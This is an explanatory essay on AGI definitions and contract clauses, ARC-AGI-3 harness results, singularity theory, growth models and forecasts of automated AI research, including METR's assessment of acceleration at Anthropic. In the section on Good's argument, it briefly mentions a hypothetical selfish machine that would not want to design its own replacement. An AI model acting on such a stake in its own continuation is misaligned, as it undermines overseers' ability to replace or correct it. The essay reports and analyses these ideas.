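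- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to use models and products no longer depended on AGI and would run through 2032, including for models built after AGI. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI by itself, which the earlier contract had reportedly forbidden until 2030. Fortune (2025) considered the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early based on one impressive model.

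The panel took the final decision away from a company that stood to gain from it. Its members would still have had to work out what "most economically valuable work" meant, but they never needed to. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both read that phrase as ending the clause.

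When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, nothing in the published terms depended on whether he was right. Under the October agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, whose confirmation would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The companies had added a profit test, then a panel, and finally settled for calendar dates and a cap on payments, which are easy to verify. This suggests that AGI is a poor legal trigger, at least when defined as loosely as in the charter. It is weaker evidence about whether an expert panel could work, because no panel ever ruled.

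### The model or the whole system?

ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, became the main evidence in the argument about Astra. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has made 25 games public. It keeps another 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* explains.

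In late August Nvidia announced that an agent called AVO had scored 100% on the public games. AVO runs on Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scores about 30% in ARC Prize's own tests. Nvidia left the model unchanged but ran it inside a "harness", software that controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. According to Nvidia, AVO has a lasting memory, which lets it build on what it has already worked out, and a supervisor, a program that detects when the agent is repeating itself without making progress and steers it towards another strategy.

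François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected within hours. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), he replied that a perfect score on the public demonstration games is not a perfect score on the benchmark, just as clearing the tutorial is not finishing a video game. ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to the public games. For example, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash that scored 96% after learning from manuals another agent had written about the same games.

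Chollet was right about the score, and Nvidia's post also states that its results do not cover the hidden games. But a harness can help just as much on games that developers haven't seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between steps and condense long histories.

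ARC Prize has a good reason to report the lower figure, because a shared, minimal harness makes it possible to compare models from different companies. TNW points out that much of the launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. On the other side, the forum user momom2 had complained in the spring that banning harnesses was like banning step-by-step reasoning on the first ARC test. OpenAI's features are also available to any developer, so the higher score reflects something customers can use.

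For economic questions, it is better to assess the whole system than the model alone, because an employer doesn't care whether the memory sits inside the model or in a file next to it. Todd argued that if a model needs scaffolding to become an AGI and nobody has built it, there is no AGI yet. By the same logic, scaffolding that exists should count. But the engineers' work must also be taken into account, because if people have to build a new harness for every job, the system still depends on their labour. AVO does fairly well on this test, since Nvidia first used it to speed up code for its chips and says it changed only the task-specific tools and scoring.

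Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covered the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, but at these prices it cost around twenty times as much per game.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people deal with at work.

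### The definitions applied

The table applies the main definitions to the best public models, mostly using evidence about GPT-6 Astra from September 2026. "Not shown" means nobody has published the evidence the definition requires.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | No verdict possible | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark |
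| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | Not shown | No published score newer than GPT-5's 57%, as of August 2026 |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | No verdict yet | Good tests for several faculties are missing |
| Morris and colleagues: "competent AGI" | Not shown | Models are strong at coding and mathematics, but Forrester found that Astra's learning ends with the session |
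| ARC Prize: acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | Astra beat the median person's move count on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize does not claim AGI |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Todd judged it clearly unmet before Astra; 72.6% on a computer-use test covers only part of paid work |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Not met | It includes physical work, and Astra cost more than people even on ARC Prize's games |
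| Fridman: building a company worth over $1 billion | Not shown | Huang called it possible in the Lex Fridman Podcast but named no such company |
| Forrester: "competent AGI" | Met, barely | Forrester scored Astra against its own criteria and found collaboration weak |

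## What is the technological singularity?

Unlike AGI, which describes what a machine can do, the technological singularity is a claim about the speed of progress. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving sensible answers, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Some writers mean the comparison literally and describe progress that accelerates towards infinity. Others mean only that people can't foresee what happens after a certain point.

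### The original texts

The word first appeared in roughly this sense in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In his one sentence on the subject, he did not mention intelligent machines or specify who had used the word.

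In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a human baby, and then, for slightly more money, of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

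Good's better-known version dates from 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. That was far too early, but he also expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI models are neural networks.

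According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely linked to computers, or through biology. Vinge cared most about unpredictability, and reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached, so that old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true.

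Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Processor clock speeds did stall in that decade, but the computing power behind AI kept rising. Computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), partly because companies bought more chips.

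The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He extended steady exponential trends, such as those in computing and gene sequencing, and asked what engineers could build at each point. According to a LessWrong article, he predicted the singularity for 2045, and the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept that date.

### Three schools that disagree

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

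| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about it |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, quickly producing superintelligence |

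The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099, long after smarter-than-human AI has arrived. If Vinge is right, nobody can make that forecast, whereas if Good is right, the forecast growth will be much too slow, because the designers will be thinking at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil's dates have the same problem. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, so machines could already be changing the pace of progress during the fifteen years before 2045.

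Some things about a world with superhuman intelligence are predictable, contrary to the strong version of Vinge's claim. A chess player who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, nobody can list what a superhuman research team would invent, but we can safely say that its factories would need energy and materials.

### Good's argument, step by step

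Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument as three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three hold only if nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Good had already noticed one such obstacle, that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead.

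Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle simulate. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but the premise is much easier to accept now. The second premise is also plausible, because the average human level is not a natural stopping point for AI.

The third premise is the weakest. A machine that is better than its designers at designing machines can build one that they could not, and its successor can do the same. Each machine in the series is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain may be small. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction illustrates the same point. If 100 improvements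 trigger 90 more, those trigger 81, and so on, the process dies out after about 1,000 improvements in total, but if the first 100 trigger 110, and those trigger 121, it keeps growing. In a later paper, Yudkowsky described the returns on reinvesting intelligence as an open problem.

A related argument concerns speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with this idea and points out that machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. The argument also assumes that only thinking takes time, but chip factories take years to build however fast their designers think.

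### How hard can the next improvement be?

An intelligence explosion can occur even if each improvement is harder than the last, as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of computers. When the software becomes twice as good, the same computers do twice as much research. Say the first doubling took 12 months.

- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next ones take 9 months, then 6.75, and all of them fit into four years.
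- If each takes twice as much work, every doubling takes 12 months, and growth is steady.
- If each takes three times as much work, the next ones take 18 months, then 27, and progress slows down.

Economists write this as

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below one if researchers get in one another's way. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ/β is greater than one.

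Researchers can estimate this ratio from past data. When software improves at a steady rate, λ/β equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grew by 20% a year and software improved by 30%, the ratio would be 1.5.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that models of this kind treat more research and better research as the same thing. They imply that enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. The objection is serious because if software only becomes more efficient to run, a laboratory gains the equivalent of more students, and the ratio can look favourable even though nobody has the next big idea.

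Research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both as possible constraints on progress. Feedback by itself is common, since better chips have long run better tools for designing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more human labour or computing power. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a much stricter definition than Good's.

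*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general treatment so far. In its model, an advance in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. Software research therefore doesn't have to overcome diminishing returns on its own, because better software can help design chips, and the profits can buy more of them.

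Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research was fully automated along with just 5% of research tasks in other sectors. Growth reached a singularity within six years. This is not a forecast from today, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research and that past trends still indicate how strong the feedback loops are. Bottlenecks did not change the result if automation spread fast enough.

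Forethought's earlier article, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, put the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with 65% for the loop of better chip technology and 80% for the loop of producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because making more chips doesn't require a steady supply of new ideas. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not do so by itself.

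### Growth that reaches infinity

The clearest example of a mathematical singularity is an economy whose growth rate rises in step with its size. Let output Y start at 1 and grow at 2% a year, then at 4% when output has doubled, 8% when it has doubled again, and so on. The growth rate is 0.02 × Y, and output after t years is

Y = 1/(1 − 0.02t)

Under this rule, the reciprocal of output, 1/Y, falls by 0.02 every year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after 50 years, when output becomes infinite.

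| Year | Output with rising growth | Growth rate | Output at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.65 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 2.12 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 2.40 |
| 46.9 | 16 | 32% | 2.55 |

On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes 25 years and the second takes 12.5, while every doubling under steady growth takes about 35 years. After ten years, output is 1.25 on the accelerating path and 1.22 on the steady one, a gap that would be hard to detect in real data.

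The growth rate does not have to rise in proportion to output for this to happen. If the growth rate is 0.02 × Y^ε, output diverges after 50/ε years for any ε (epsilon) above zero. That takes a century if ε is 0.5 and 500 years if ε is 0.1. In the formula for software research, λ − β plays the same role as ε, so even a tiny advantage over diminishing returns leads to a singularity in theory, though it may take a very long time.

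No real economy can produce infinite output, because it has finite energy and materials, and machines take time to build and move. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an endless explosion, but argues that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. The formula does show that something has to slow the process behind it before year 50, but it doesn't show what that will be or how large the economy will be by then.

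A famous calculation failed in this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. On that day a little over eight billion people were alive, because population growth had begun to slow within about a decade of the prediction.

Growth can transform an economy long before any such limit matters. In the example, growth passes 30% a year when output is only 15 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a finite speed-up of this sort, with a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Once the two are similar in size, overall research effort should grow much faster. They expect mathematics and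 computer science to speed up more than drug development, which needs slow experiments.

### What the last 12,000 years suggest

Economic growth has sped up before as the economy got larger. For most of history, better farming methods fed more people rather than making each person richer. A population of ten million would have about ten times as many ideas as a population of one million, and everyone could use the same good idea. The larger population would therefore improve its techniques faster and grow faster.

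This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, although output per person has kept rising. Higher output no longer brings a matching increase in the number of researchers.

AI could repair the loop, because people can use output to build machines. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes Tom Davidson's 2021 proposal that ideas could lead to more AI systems, which would have more ideas, just as ideas once led to more people. Davidson gave a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. In 2020, David Roodman fitted an accelerating-growth model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model's central estimate, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that growth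 is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast of infinite output.

The old data are a weak basis for such curves. Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE, so researchers mostly estimate the population and multiply it by an assumed income close to subsistence. Even for the year 1, population estimates differ by about a factor of two. The resulting output series largely repeats the population figures, so it can't provide independent evidence that output and population drove each other.

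The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Fund UberTool?* that sets of tools sometimes improve one another very quickly, but that these bursts usually run out. He counts at most three in history that substantially changed the world's growth rate for long. A few jumps, with fairly steady growth between them, can look like a smooth accelerating curve when the data points are few and uncertain. If Hanson is right, the past shows that growth can jump but not that another jump is due. The case for another jump then depends mainly on whether machines can replace people in the loop, and ancient population figures contain little information about that.

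### How economists define it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of singularity. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but remains finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a particular date, as in the 50-year example.

The first type can arise without any explosion in research. Suppose machines do all the work and never wear out, and their owners reinvest a fixed share of output. If each machine then becomes 2% more productive every year, the growth rate of the stock of machines doubles about every 35 years. If the stock grows by 3% a year at first, for example, it grows by 6% a year after 35 years, 12% after 70 and 24% after 105. Output grows about two percentage points faster than the stock of machines, because each machine also produces more. Output's growth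 rate keeps rising but is finite at every date. The second type requires a stronger feedback loop, such as one in which higher output also makes productivity improve faster.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus treats the singularity as a sharp rise in economic growth and asks how it could appear in ordinary statistics. He considers two routes, both of which depend on how easily information technology can replace other things.

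On the demand side, buyers would have to shift spending towards products that improve quickly. Suppose computing makes up 10% of spending and grows by 20% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Total growth is then 2.9%. If computing rises to half of all spending, growth is 10.5%. But if cheap computing leads people to spend only 1% of their money on it and more on haircuts and housing, growth falls to 1.2%.

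On the supply side, machines would have to replace workers easily enough for capital to take a growing share of income. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson quotes one of Nordhaus's simulations, which holds labour constant, makes capital 10% more productive each year, and sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. In a simplified version with a fixed number of machines, each year's growth is capital's share of income multiplied by 10%, so growth rises as that share rises. If the share starts at 40%, growth starts at 4%. After 50 years the share is about 63%, and growth is about 6%. Reinvesting some of the output in more machines would raise growth further.

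Nordhaus derived six predictions from the supply-side model, and Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up but was slowing, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*. The post also says that capital's share should approach 100%, and it interprets Nordhaus as ruling out a singularity before 2100.

Recent US figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics also show that productivity growth is no faster than its postwar average and that workers still receive just over half of business income, so capital's share is far from 100%.

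These tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way in the years they cover. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because they measure how well past machines replaced workers. An accelerating economy can also look ordinary for a long time. In the 50-year example, growth is still 4% at the halfway point.

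## When do forecasters expect these changes, and on what evidence?

Among prominent forecasters, those with the shortest timelines now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. In a survey of AI researchers three years earlier, the middle forecast for automating every job was 2116. AI improved quickly in between, but the two groups also answered different questions using different methods, and neither predicted economic growth.

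### Asking people

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do this for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116.

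A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The 69-year gap must therefore come largely from the wording of the questions. Slow adoption can't explain it, because both questions were about feasibility. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Forecasts also change quickly. A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060.

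In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel survey of AI experts that described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts gave this scenario a probability of about 23%. Using scenarios avoids arguments over the word "AGI", but each one combines several achievements that may not arrive together.

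Users of the forecasting site Metaculus must agree in advance on what event they are forecasting. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems. In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away, and in December 2024 it was 2031. The strict criteria make it possible to settle the question, but the car requirement makes the date partly a forecast about robots. The system imagined in an earlier section, which does all remote office work but can't handle objects, would fail that requirement.

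### Extending trends

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he later added 2045 for the singularity. He has kept the same dates for longer than almost any other forecaster. He reasoned mainly from the falling price of computing, which indicates when hardware as powerful as a brain will be cheap but not when anyone will know how to program it. His 2029 date looked early for most of the time since, but some of the forecasts below are now earlier.

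METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress on tasks closer to real work. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a specialist two hours, and more of the shorter ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

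Later models beat that trend. The newsletter Understanding AI lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April the doubling time had fallen to three or four months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

The choice of doubling time changes the forecast by about two years. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, a model would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2028 if each doubling took three and a half months, or in mid-2030 if each took seven.

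It's also unclear what a 2,000-hour horizon would mean for jobs. The tasks all involve software and have clear criteria for success, and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

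METR also has trouble keeping up with model capabilities. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Long tasks are difficult to measure because confirming that a task takes a month means paying a skilled person to work on it for that long.

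The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress has sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including the time horizon. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People invented the reasoning technique, so the faster trend doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

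### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI does speed up its own development, extending past trends will give dates that are too late. The best evidence on whether it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

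They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

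METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

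Outsiders can therefore examine the argument that progress has sped up, but they have to trust METR's explanation of why. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, so its judgement deserves some weight. It also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The public data allow at least one other reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum posts, redraws METR's chart as a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one, and a one-off jump gives no basis for extrapolation.

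In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report gave a clearer estimate, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

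#### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on better algorithms and on the computing power used for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
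2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments doesn't speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but the second step relies heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for two thirds of research instead of half, a threefold gain in algorithms would take about five times as much labour instead of nine times.

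People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since, and such experiments have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that a follow-up study, which paid $50 an hour instead of $150, was missing the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

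#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more of its own data, though no outside evaluator has made a comparable assessment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the time of the announcement, agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day a person worked. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

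OpenAI followed this on 18 November with a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help had changed as follows between March and October:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

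Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. Those interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights. If they are right, AI has started to contribute ideas as well as code, although interviews can't establish how much.

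#### A sharp bend in one curve

A few days later OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should track a model's pretraining loss and use it for shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that comes next.

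OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because the first line is almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. Over the same period the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, so most of the gains must have come from something other than pretraining. A direct comparison supports this. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,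 attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have done any of the research. The post suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The sample of code is also small, and during the period OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may have distorted the comparison. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether.

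Broader measures of ability don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved greatly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

### From a speed-up to a date

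The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, used METR's findings to make new forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the member of the group who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

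They first estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. They then used several methods to estimate a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 | The estimates are accurate and keep growing exponentially |
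| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | The trend continues without speeding up |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the ECI | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Better software can sustain acceleration by itself |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model is otherwise sound |

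Most of these methods depend directly or indirectly on data from Anthropic, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's benchmark scores or staff estimates overstate progress, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

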